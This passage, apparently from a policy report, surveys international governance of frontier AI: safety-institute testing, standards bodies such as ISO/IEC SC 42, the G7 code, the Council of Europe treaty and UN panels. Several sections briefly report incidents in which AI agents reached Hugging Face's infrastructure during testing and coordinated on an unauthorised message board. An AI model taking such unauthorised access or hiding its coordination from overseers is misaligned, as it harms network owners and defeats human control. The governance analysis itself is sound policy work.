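Shared testing therefore needs the consent of the developer and, in practice, of the government where the developer is based. Britain had money, expertise, a signed agreement with the American institute and a close alliance, but its access to American models still depended on a decision in Washington. It has since broadened its partnerships, and in October it renewed an agreement with Canada to develop compatible security standards, share sensitive information and explore coordinated evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada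 Renewed AI Security Partnership*. The agreement will help both countries build skills, but neither can grant the other access to an American model. An international testing body would have the same problem unless the states where developers are based promised it access in advance.

### Three ways for the institutes to write standards

The 2024 paper *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* examines whether the institutes could help write international standards in addition to their testing work. It compares three groups of countries that might do this, and rates each on responsiveness (how fast it could write and revise a standard), legitimacy (how widely others would accept the result) and technical expertise.

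| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, possibly with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| Globally inclusive | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how a model works inside |

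In the first model, the institutes of the Seoul signatories would write standards for themselves through their network. A small group of like-minded countries could move quickly and agree on how much risk to accept, so the paper assigns thresholds to this group. If its members made the standards binding, other countries might copy them, much as they have copied EU rules. But China might reject them as the work of a rich countries' club. The institutes would also need more staff and wider mandates, since most were not set up to write standards.

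The second model includes China. The paper suggests that the United States and China begin with procedures, such as what a developer does after an incident, because these build trust without requiring agreement on values. China might not want to join a group of American allies, so the talks could involve only one institute from each side. The main obstacle, according to the paper, is American suspicion of China's conduct in standards bodies. Talks between two governments would also leave out most of the world, along with industry and civil society.

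In the third model, the institutes would advise their countries' delegations to the AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. This model would be the easiest to start because the committee already exists and has published standards. However, the committee is slow and normally revises a standard only every five years. The paper gives it a low score for expertise because most delegates are generalists, but the institutes could provide the missing expertise.

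The paper recommends using all three together, with the institutes as the link between them. This is incomplete but sensible, because a threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities has to change faster than a glossary, and one procedure would not suit both.

However, the ratings are judgments, and events since 2024 have weakened the case for the first model. The paper describes the Seoul group as well aligned, yet the access dispute arose between two of its closest members. The paper also relies on the institutes' expertise, which comes largely from testing unreleased models. The network has so far produced advice on method but no safety threshold, so the high rating for responsiveness describes what such a group could do if its governments asked it to. The second model would include the two countries that matter most, but it depends on both wanting to talk.

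### The Hiroshima code and the OECD's questionnaire

The G7 asked developers to describe their own precautions, whereas institutes examine models from outside. The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 under Japan's presidency, and on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, its leaders endorsed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.

The code has eleven points. Developers should look for risks before and after release, including by red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They should watch for misuse, publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, protect model weights from theft and help people recognise AI-made content. Other points cover safety research, technical standards, personal data and the use of AI for problems such as climate change. The code sets no threshold and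 specifies no test that a model must pass.

At first nobody could tell whether a company followed the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, so the OECD launched a reporting framework in February 2025. The framework is a questionnaire whose seven parts cover how a company identifies risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, what it tells the public, how it governs itself and handles incidents, how it marks AI-made content, what safety research it supports, and how it serves wider human interests. A company has to explain, for instance, how it classifies risks and whether it uses independent outside testers. The OECD publishes the answers.

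When the OECD reviewed the first round of voluntary reports in September 2025, 20 organisations had submitted them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Japanese companies such as NTT and Fujitsu. The reports cover a good part of frontier development in the G7 countries but none in China.

The OECD does not audit the answers. A company that says it commissions outside tests doesn't have to show the results, and one that leaves out an embarrassing incident faces no penalty. The OECD's country reviews on bribery are much tougher, but they examine governments, which have agreed by treaty to let others assess them.

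The published reports still have some value because they put companies' answers to the same questions side by side, and because a false public statement carries more risk than a vague promise. They would be more useful if an institute that had tested a company's models could comment on its answers. A common questionnaire could also save companies work. Faveri and colleagues observe that companies face so many principles, frameworks and standards that they are unsure which to follow, and a developer that signed the Seoul commitments, the Hiroshima code and the Paris call now has three overlapping sets of promises to report on.

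### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only treaty among these arrangements. The Council's 46 member states negotiated it with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Unlike the safety institutes, it focuses on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

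States that join the treaty must make sure that the use of AI by public authorities, and by companies acting for them, respects human rights and does not undermine democratic institutions. They must provide remedies for people whose rights AI systems have violated. They must also have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks, and must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. For other private companies, which include nearly all frontier developers, each state may apply the treaty's duties directly or take "other appropriate measures" to the same end. Giving states this choice helped keep the United States in the negotiations, and it allows two members to treat the same developer differently.

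The treaty has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although they must still respect international law. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This last exemption matters a great deal for frontier AI, because the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents both happened during testing. A lawyer could argue that the exception for harmful testing makes the treaty apply to an agent loose on other people's networks, but the treaty does not specify how the developer should have contained it.

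Under the convention, member states will meet as a Conference of the Parties, with staff from the Council of Europe, and report to it on what they have done. The other arrangements don't provide for this. On paper, the conference is close to a standing forum, but its mandate is to protect rights, and the text gives it no power to test models or inspect developers.

The United States, Britain, the EU, Norway and Israel were among the first to sign the convention, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. A state must ratify the convention to be bound by it. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. By mid-2025, too few had done so. The Council's treaty office keeps the current list. The American entry could change, since the Biden administration signed the convention and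 its successor has rejected global governance of AI.

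## Can technical standards bodies set safety standards for frontier AI?

Technical standards bodies are obvious candidates for a standing forum because they have permanent staff, members and voting rules, which the AI summits lack, and American and Chinese experts attend the same committees. Their standards already cover products as different as shipping containers and pacemakers. However, their work on AI consists mostly of definitions, management procedures and test methods, and none of it sets a level of danger at which a developer must hold back a model.

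### Who writes the standards and who votes

The most important committee for AI standards is SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run together. Three other organisations or pairs of organisations also write AI standards.

| Body | Who votes | Example of its AI work |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC, through SC 42 | National standards bodies, one vote each | ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation |
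| International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency | Governments have the final say; companies and universities can join the work | F.748.44 on benchmarks for foundation models |
| IEEE, an association of engineers | Individual engineers or, in some projects, companies | IEEE 7000 on ethical concerns in system design |
| CEN and CENELEC, for Europe | National standards bodies, with more weight for larger countries | Standards to support the EU's AI Act |

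Each country has one national body in ISO, such as BSI in Britain or DIN in Germany. Some are government agencies and others are private associations, so a country's vote does not always reflect its government's position. Under the 2026 ISO/IEC rules, a national body can join a committee as a participating member, which must vote on every draft, or as an observer, which can comment. All national bodies may vote on the last two drafts, even if they are not on the committee.

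Working groups draft the standards. National bodies appoint the experts, who act in a personal capacity but often work for companies with an interest in the result. This is hard to avoid with frontier AI, because much of the knowledge is inside the companies. Outside organisations can comment on drafts, and some can propose projects, but they cannot vote. To have these rights across a whole committee, an organisation must be a non-profit legal entity with members across a broad region. The network of safety institutes is informal and might not qualify, though its members could still send experts through their national bodies.

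### From proposal to publication

An ISO/IEC standard normally passes through five steps.

1. **Proposal.** A national body or another authorised proposer suggests a project. The committee's participating members have 12 weeks to vote, or eight if the chair shortens the period. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, must promise experts.
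2. **Working draft.** The experts write a text and revise it until they reach consensus among themselves.
3. **Committee draft.** Members have between eight and 16 weeks to comment. The chair then judges whether there is consensus, which means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue. It does not mean unanimity, so no country has a veto. The chair can skip this step.
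4. **Enquiry draft.** All national bodies have 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. **Final draft and publication.** If the text needs technical changes after the enquiry, members usually vote once more. Otherwise it can go straight to publication. A planner from ISO allows about five months for a final vote and publication.

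The official time limit runs from when members approve the proposal. Standard Norge's course for committee members, *Opplæringstrinn II*, lists up to 36 months for the default path and about nine for the shortest, which goes directly to the enquiry stage. An older ISO planner also lists a 24-month accelerated track. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final approval stage after 36 months, although a full International Standard can get one extension of up to a year. Members can also study an idea for up to 24 months before proposing it. At the slowest pace the rules allow, a standard would take more than six years from idea to publication.

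The deadlines are stricter than they used to be. In ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a long-time member of the ISO/IEC security committee, who admits to being somewhat cynical, predicts that some standards will be less polished as a result. The member also warns that a national body could raise side issues until a project it dislikes runs out of time. Nobody has a formal veto, but because projects that miss the deadline are cancelled automatically, governments that would prefer to have no international rules on a subject could use delay much like one.

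### Singapore's proposal for testing generative AI

Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, the project closest to the safety institutes' work. It concerns systems that take a text prompt and produce text, such as chatbots. The proposal, reproduced in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, describes current methods for testing these systems as fragmented and says the project would make results easier to reproduce and compare.

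The proposal combines benchmarking and red teaming. In benchmarking, testers give a system a fixed set of tasks and score its answers against a target chosen in advance. Red teamers improvise their attacks, so they can find weaknesses that a fixed list would miss. The proposal cites the safety institutes' first two joint exercises as examples of combining such methods, so the institutes' work has already reached an international committee.

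Testers who followed Singapore's proposed standard would use the same terms, consider the same kinds of risk and document their results in similar ways, but it deliberately leaves out quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. The British test of Mythos showed that the number of attempts can decide the result. Two laboratories could follow the standard, run very different numbers of attempts and reach opposite conclusions.

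Its coverage is also narrow for frontier AI. The red teaming part covers only attacks through prompts, which excludes data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and model inversion, where an attacker reconstructs that data from the model. The proposal does not mention agents, although agents caused both the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents. It mostly names risks of ordinary products (false statements, toxic language, bias and leaks of sensitive data), so it would be more useful to a bank choosing a chatbot than to a government worried about biological weapons.

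The vote on the proposal closed on 10 June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a page on the website of Serbia's standards institute (ISS). Singapore presented the project at an SC 42 meeting it hosted in April 2026. ISO's project page lists it at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project. A working group has prepared a draft, but the project has not reached the stage at which national bodies comment on drafts.

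Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls the project the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. ISO lists it as a Technical Specification, which committees can use when they are not ready to agree on a full International Standard. This is a sensible choice for methods that are still changing, but it has less authority. SC 42 also began a project on red teaming of AI more generally in April 2025, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, and its report on benchmarking entered publication in February 2026, according to iTeh's *ISO/IEC TR 42106*.

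The best argument for SC 42 is its membership. More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts were expected at the Singapore meeting, including delegations from the United States and China, according to the announcement. The network of safety institutes has never included China, so a test method from SC 42 is more likely to be accepted in both countries. However, Ng Cher Pong, who heads Singapore's digital regulator, told the meeting that standard-setting "cannot afford to move at a glacial pace", according to *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework* (Galvez, 2026).

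The ITU had already finished a text on a similar subject, Recommendation F.748.44 (2025), which describes how to benchmark foundation models. Singapore's claim to be first therefore depends on how narrowly one defines "of its kind". ITU Recommendations are voluntary unless a state writes them into law. F.748.44 helps people compare what models can do, but it does not set a score above which a model is too dangerous to release.

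ISO, the IEC and the ITU held an International AI Standards Summit in Seoul in December 2025 to coordinate their work. The statement they issued there is separate from the Seoul Declaration that governments signed in 2024. In it, they promise to consider the social effects of AI when they write standards, pay more attention to human rights, involve a wider range of people and help countries build the skills to take part. These promises could make the committees more representative, which matters for poorer countries that rarely have experts to send. The three organisations did not promise thresholds for frontier models or a faster procedure for writing standards.

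### Three years against four months

AI systems change much faster than standards committees work. One common measure is the length of the tasks a system can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AI Security Institute, 2026) puts the doubling time at about four months, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a similar figure. If that trend held, task length would double six times during a 24-month standards project and nine times during a 36-month one.

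Suppose that models can do one-hour tasks when a committee approves a project, and that this length doubles every four months. After two years, they would be able to do 64-hour tasks. A year later, they would be able to do 512-hour tasks, which is about three months of full-time work for a person. The usual five years before a revision would allow another fifteen doublings.

Slow publication is a serious problem for any standard that names particular tasks. To identify dangerous models, a committee might choose a cyberattack that no current model can carry out. By the time it published the standard, every new model might be able to complete the attack, and the test would no longer distinguish the dangerous models from the rest.

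But the comparison is less informative than it seems. METR, which produces the most widely used measurements, considers its values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, so nobody can be sure the trend will continue for three years. Task length also doesn't measure danger. A model that can work for twice as long is not necessarily twice as likely to help someone build a weapon, and it might become useful to an attacker after one more doubling or after ten.

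Some rules also go out of date slowly. A requirement to give outside evaluators access to models with the safety filters switched off would be as useful in three years as today, and so would a common definition of an incident. Committees can finish before the 36-month limit, though the example of 42119-8 doesn't suggest that those working on AI often manage it in nine months. Parliaments and treaty negotiators are not obviously faster, so a new intergovernmental body would face the same difficulty unless its members gave it a quicker procedure.

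One solution would be to put the method in the standard and let a smaller group update the tasks and thresholds every few months. ISO already has a similar arrangement for currency codes, which a separate agency updates between editions. But choosing a new threshold for dangerous capabilities would be much more contentious than adding a currency, and members would have to trust the smaller group with a decision that could delay a company's product.

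### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, avoids the problem of speed because it applies to organisations rather than models. ISO and the IEC published it in December 2023. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls its use or development of AI. The organisation has to set objectives, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An outside certifier then checks that these procedures exist and that staff follow them.

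Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and other large technology companies also have certificates. The standard applies to organisations of any kind, so a hospital that uses AI to schedule appointments could get one too.

The standard lets an organisation choose its own criteria for acceptable risk, within the law, and the certifier does not test whether a model can help with a cyberattack or evade human control. A company could therefore follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model because its criteria were too lax or its tests too weak. The certificate is still worth having because, without clear responsibilities or records, a company would have trouble applying any threshold and an investigator would have trouble finding out what went wrong.

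Choy Sauw Kook, a director-general at Enterprise Singapore, said at the April meeting that adoption depends on credible testing, certification and accreditation, according to Galvez. In accreditation, an independent body checks the certifiers. Singapore has a national accreditation programme under ISO/IEC 42001, as the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia notes.

Technical committees set numerical safety limits in other fields. The IEC's standard for medical electrical equipment, for example, limits how much current may leak through a patient, because doctors know roughly how much current can disturb a heart. No one has comparable knowledge of how a frontier AI system's test scores relate to harm in the world. How much risk the public should bear is also a political question, which an engineer on a national delegation has no mandate to answer.

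### Europe's late standards

The EU has gone furthest in connecting technical standards to AI law. Its AI Act states in general terms what providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must do about risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to supply the detail in harmonised standards. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the duties it covers. Providers may comply in another way, but must then show that their approach meets the Act's requirements.

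The committee missed its April 2025 deadline for the standards. The first major draft, on quality management, reached the enquiry stage only in October 2025. That month CEN and CENELEC approved exceptional measures to speed up the work, including permission to publish some standards without a final vote. They aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The delay was one of the main reasons for postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

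These standards concern high-risk uses, and frontier models fall into a different legal category. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies on a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in less than a year with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. The Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and Meta refused. Under the code, developers of these models should define levels of risk, evaluate their models and report serious incidents. Companies can use the code to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists.

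The code took less than a year and the harmonised standards have taken more than three, although both were prepared under the same law. This is probably largely because the experts who drafted the code did not need to win a vote among national bodies. They also let developers define most of the thresholds, so the code did not set a common limit.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Standards bodies cannot make anyone follow their standards, but legislators, buyers and trade rules can. Legislators can copy a standard into law or refer to it, as the EU does. Australia plans something similar for frontier AI. Its government announced on 10 November 2026, after the Medicare incident, that it would legislate mandatory protections through the Australian AI Standards, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Frontier developers operating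 in Australia would have to allow independent evaluations, report incidents rapidly and respond to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with penalties, and the country's AI safety institute would follow global standards as they evolve. The government has not yet published a draft law, a start date or any thresholds, so an international test method could still influence all three if it were ready in time.

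Even without legislation, buyers such as government departments and banks can refuse to buy from a supplier that lacks a certificate. Many already ask for ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent of 42001 for information security. This influences only developers who want the contract, and it mostly concerns the finished product, whereas the incidents of 2026 happened during testing. The signatories of the Paris call promised to develop and adhere to common technical standards, according to BetaKit, so a finished standard for frontier models would have some willing users.

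Trade law also gives governments a reason to use international standards, though this route is less familiar. The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade binds all WTO members, including the United States, China and the EU. Article 2.4 requires members to base their technical rules for products on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly complete. They may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for their legitimate aims, which include national security and the protection of health. Under Article 2.5, a rule that pursues such an aim and follows the international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

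A dispute over sardines shows how a voluntary standard can have legal consequences once a government decides to regulate. The EU allowed only one species to be sold as preserved "sardines", which shut out a Peruvian species. An international food standard allowed other species if the label made the difference clear. Peru complained and won in 2002 because the EU had not based its rule on that standard.

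If SC 42 published a strong standard for testing frontier models, a government that adopted it would have a good defence against the complaint that it was protecting its own companies. But if the standard were weak, a developer's home state could use it to challenge a country that demanded more, and that country might have to argue that the standard was not enough for its security.

It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. The agreement covers goods, but people mostly use frontier models as online services, for which WTO rules on standards are looser. The WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can delay a ruling by appealing. The agreement also does not oblige any state to regulate AI, so it makes national rules more alike only where governments have already decided to have them.

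WTO members have also agreed on principles for developing international standards, including openness, transparency and consensus. In a 2012 ruling on tuna labels, the WTO's appeals body held that an organisation's text counts as an international standard only if the organisation is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. ISO and the IEC have a strong claim to meet this test. A network of ten allied governments probably would not meet it, and a group of American companies certainly would not.

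### The companies' own Standards Authority

In 2026 three American companies began to plan their own standards body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who in July called for the United States to create an organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

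Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight. A draft executive order for a public-private regulator stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's story. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

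Under the plan, the authority's main tasks would be to support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify outside auditors. It would also set the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. Some members thought the US government's testing center had too few resources for the job, but it was unclear how the center and the authority would divide the work.

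Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, a former White House science adviser, though the companies had not approached everyone on the list. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be included in the first round of evaluations, but the authority's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough.

The companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. FINRA has powers that the AI plan lacks. The law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and must approve most changes to its rules. FINRA can also fine or expel its members, and expelled members can usually no longer do business with the public. Stan (2026)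 notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies have not said what enforcement powers their authority would have. If membership is voluntary, a developer that dislikes a finding could leave.

Critics object that the companies would write the rules for themselves and their competitors. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Others fear that certification would keep out smaller companies and developers of open models. Even a well-meant standard could have this effect, because large companies can more easily pay for months of testing. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, according to Stan.

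Sam Altman supports a federal framework but thinks the main laboratories must set up a standards body even without government backing, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). This is a reasonable argument for starting, since the companies have the expertise and the government had declined to lead, but a weak one for leaving the body without a supervisor. If the companies wrote the rule on incidents, they could leave out the ones that embarrass them most, and outsiders might never find out.

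Anthropic has also asked for rules that it could not change by itself. Its draft federal bill would make outside evaluators register with the US Department of Commerce and report imminent severe risks within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A judge could stop a model at the department's request, but only if the risk were foreseeable, near-term and above a high threshold, such as damage of more than $1 billion. The bill would also override some state laws. It counters the claim that the companies want no outside control, though Gomez could fairly point out that one of those companies drafted it.

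The White House accord of 29 September increased the need for such standards but did not set any. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page text with President Trump. Under the accord, each company developing frontier models should have an outside auditor or evaluator check its controls, but the text does not specify what to test or who should do the testing, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The planned authority could fill this gap, and it might have a wider membership than the original three companies, since Meta and Nvidia also signed the accord.

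The planned authority had no confirmed launch as of early December 2026. Hassabis, who gave up running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, said he would devote more time to policy. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), on 4 December he backed a set of principles that King Charles III presented to AI companies at Buckingham Palace, and he has called for international standards. The authority would not be international in that sense, even if foreign companies joined. Nothing reported about its design gives other governments a vote, and Chinese developers would have little reason to accept certificates from a body founded by their American competitors.

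## What has the United Nations built?

The United Nations has an advantage over the summits and the allied networks because every state already belongs to it. In 2025 it created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI. In autumn 2026 the Security Council, a special summit in Barbados and a committee of the General Assembly also took up the subject. At the UN, governments can now hear and discuss the same evidence, but they do not yet have a way to agree on what a frontier developer must do.

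### The 118 countries left out

In 2023 Guterres set up an expert advisory body on AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), looked at seven international initiatives outside the UN: the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20, a declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI (a group of mostly rich democracies), a G7 ministers' statement, the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention, and the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Only the G7 countries had taken part in all seven. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none.

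A few of the 118 countries have probably signed something since that count, because only 75 countries had taken part in any of the seven initiatives and more than 80 signed the New Delhi Declaration in 2026. But signing a finished text doesn't mean a country had a say in it. According to ITU figures also cited in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), more than 150 countries have no major computing hub for AI, so their governments would mostly have to rely on someone else's tests of a frontier model.

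The advisory body recommended an independent scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. It did not recommend an agency with monitoring and enforcement powers, though it thought states might need one if the risks became more serious. Member states took up the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy from September 2024. The General Assembly created both with resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Abstimmungsverhalten der CH in der 79. UNO GV* (2025), a list of Switzerland's UN votes.

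### The Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms and speak for themselves rather than for their governments. No more than two may come from the same country or institution. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI and publish a yearly report, which should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. For example, the Panel may write that a certain kind of test often misses dangerous behaviour, but it may not tell governments to require a better one.

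Guterres chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by the ITU, the UN's digital office and UNESCO, according to Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*. The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with more countries in favour than have backed any declaration from the AI summits. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

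According to Shorouk News, the American diplomat Lauren Lovelace objected that the UN had gone far beyond its mandate and that the selection of the Panel's members had been opaque. The first objection is weak, because the Panel has no power over any government or company. The second is stronger. UN officials reduced 2,600 names to 40, and the Assembly approved the list as a whole, so a government that doubted one member could only vote against the whole list or let it pass.

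The Panel completed a preliminary report in time for the July 2026 Dialogue. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the report found no robust way to evaluate autonomous AI agents. That same month, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's infrastructure. The report also covered deepfakes, child sexual abuse material and the environmental impact of data centres, and counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, most of them voluntary and at the level of individual companies.

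The Panel also publishes shorter briefs. In one, released as the General Assembly opened in September, it described how the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The brief appeared about two months after the attack, which is fast for an international body. In another, released just before the Barbados summit, the Panel reported that models work far worse in many languages and can be less safe in them, as the safety institutes had found in tests across ten languages.

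Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the Panel and also chairs the International AI Safety Report. The Safety Report goes deeper into the risks of general-purpose AI, but it depends on British staff. The Panel has a much broader scope and a mandate from the General Assembly, so it would continue if the British government withdrew its support. Governments should be a little careful about treating agreement between the two as independent confirmation, since both also draw on much of the same research.

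### The Global Dialogue

Resolution 79/325 also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual two-day meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit. The second is due in New York in May 2027.

Participants in the Dialogue can hear from the Panel and compare national policies, and the chairs can publish a summary. The Dialogue is not a negotiation, so it cannot adopt a treaty or a standard. Under the resolution, the chairs of the second session are also to seek common understandings among governments on the priorities for AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in 2027. Agreement on priorities would still leave the content of any safeguard undecided.

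Camelli and de Mooij note that the Dialogue also received no new funds from the UN's regular budget, so it relies on voluntary contributions and existing UN staff. Before the first session, they warned against two days of scripted national statements. They wanted the first two sessions to prepare a roadmap with annexes, one of them a common framework for testing frontier models with shared risk categories and disclosure rules. Such a document would be useful, but governments would have to negotiate it elsewhere because the Dialogue's format rules out negotiation.

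Attendance was probably the first session's main achievement. According to allAfrica, Guterres said at the Barbados summit that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. He can hardly have meant this literally, because the Paris summit of 2025 had participants from more than 100 countries, and the two figures add up to more than the UN's total membership. He may have meant governments that had never joined formal talks on governing AI, which would fit the advisory body's count of 118.

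The main idea to come out of Geneva was a "Dialogue of Dialogues". A UN hub would link existing groups and help their rules work together, rather than the UN writing one set of rules for everyone. Smaller coalitions connected through the hub could go ahead on a shared problem, such as marking AI-made content, and others could adopt the result later. Costa Rica suggested a minimum version by 2027: common terms, comparable categories of risk, consistent documentation, incident reports that different regulators can read, and methods for testing in several languages.

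Chatham House likes the idea because these steps are technical and could go ahead while the great powers disagree. It compares the approach to the UN's climate panel, civil aviation organisation and health organisation, but the comparison with aviation is generous. Under the aviation treaty, a state that departs from an international standard must formally report the difference, and auditors inspect national safety systems. The Dialogue of Dialogues would involve no such reporting duty or inspections. Chatham House accepts that the Dialogue could not bind the United States or China and could, if handled badly, worsen the fragmentation it is meant to reduce.

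Common terms would still help. A government cannot compare two countries' incident reports if one country counts an agent that escapes during a test and the other counts only harm to customers. Costa Rica's list would solve that problem, but each government would decide for itself how to respond to an incident.

The ITU's AI for Good Global Commission is separate from the Panel and the Dialogue, which get their mandates from the General Assembly. Anything the Commission recommends would have to go through the ITU's usual procedure to become a technical standard.

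### The Security Council hears the companies

Unlike the Panel and the Dialogue, the Security Council can adopt resolutions that bind every UN member. It used this power in 2004 to require all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. A similar resolution would be the fastest legal way to bind all states to rules on frontier AI, but it would need votes from nine of the fifteen members and no veto from any of the five permanent members.

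The Security Council held meetings on AI in 2023 and 2024. According to the Center on International Cooperation, its meeting on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting and argued that AI makes expertise useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain, which would make the technology a matter of international peace and security.

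Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, briefed the members. Altman asked for common standards and for secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to share new vulnerabilities, Xinhua reported. He also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

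Delangue said Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Filters meant to stop attackers had hindered a victim. A safety standard that requires such filters would need a quick way to give defenders access.

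The permanent members then took quite different positions.

尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, report that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, urged countries to write rules together within the UN and to set up a global mechanism for governing AI. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that governments must ensure that AI is safe and that its developers are transparent. He pointed to Britain's G20 presidency rather than to a new UN body, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

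Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. He also accused certain major powers, apparently meaning the United States, of seeking "digital hegemony" and warned that rival blocs would produce incompatible technical standards, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

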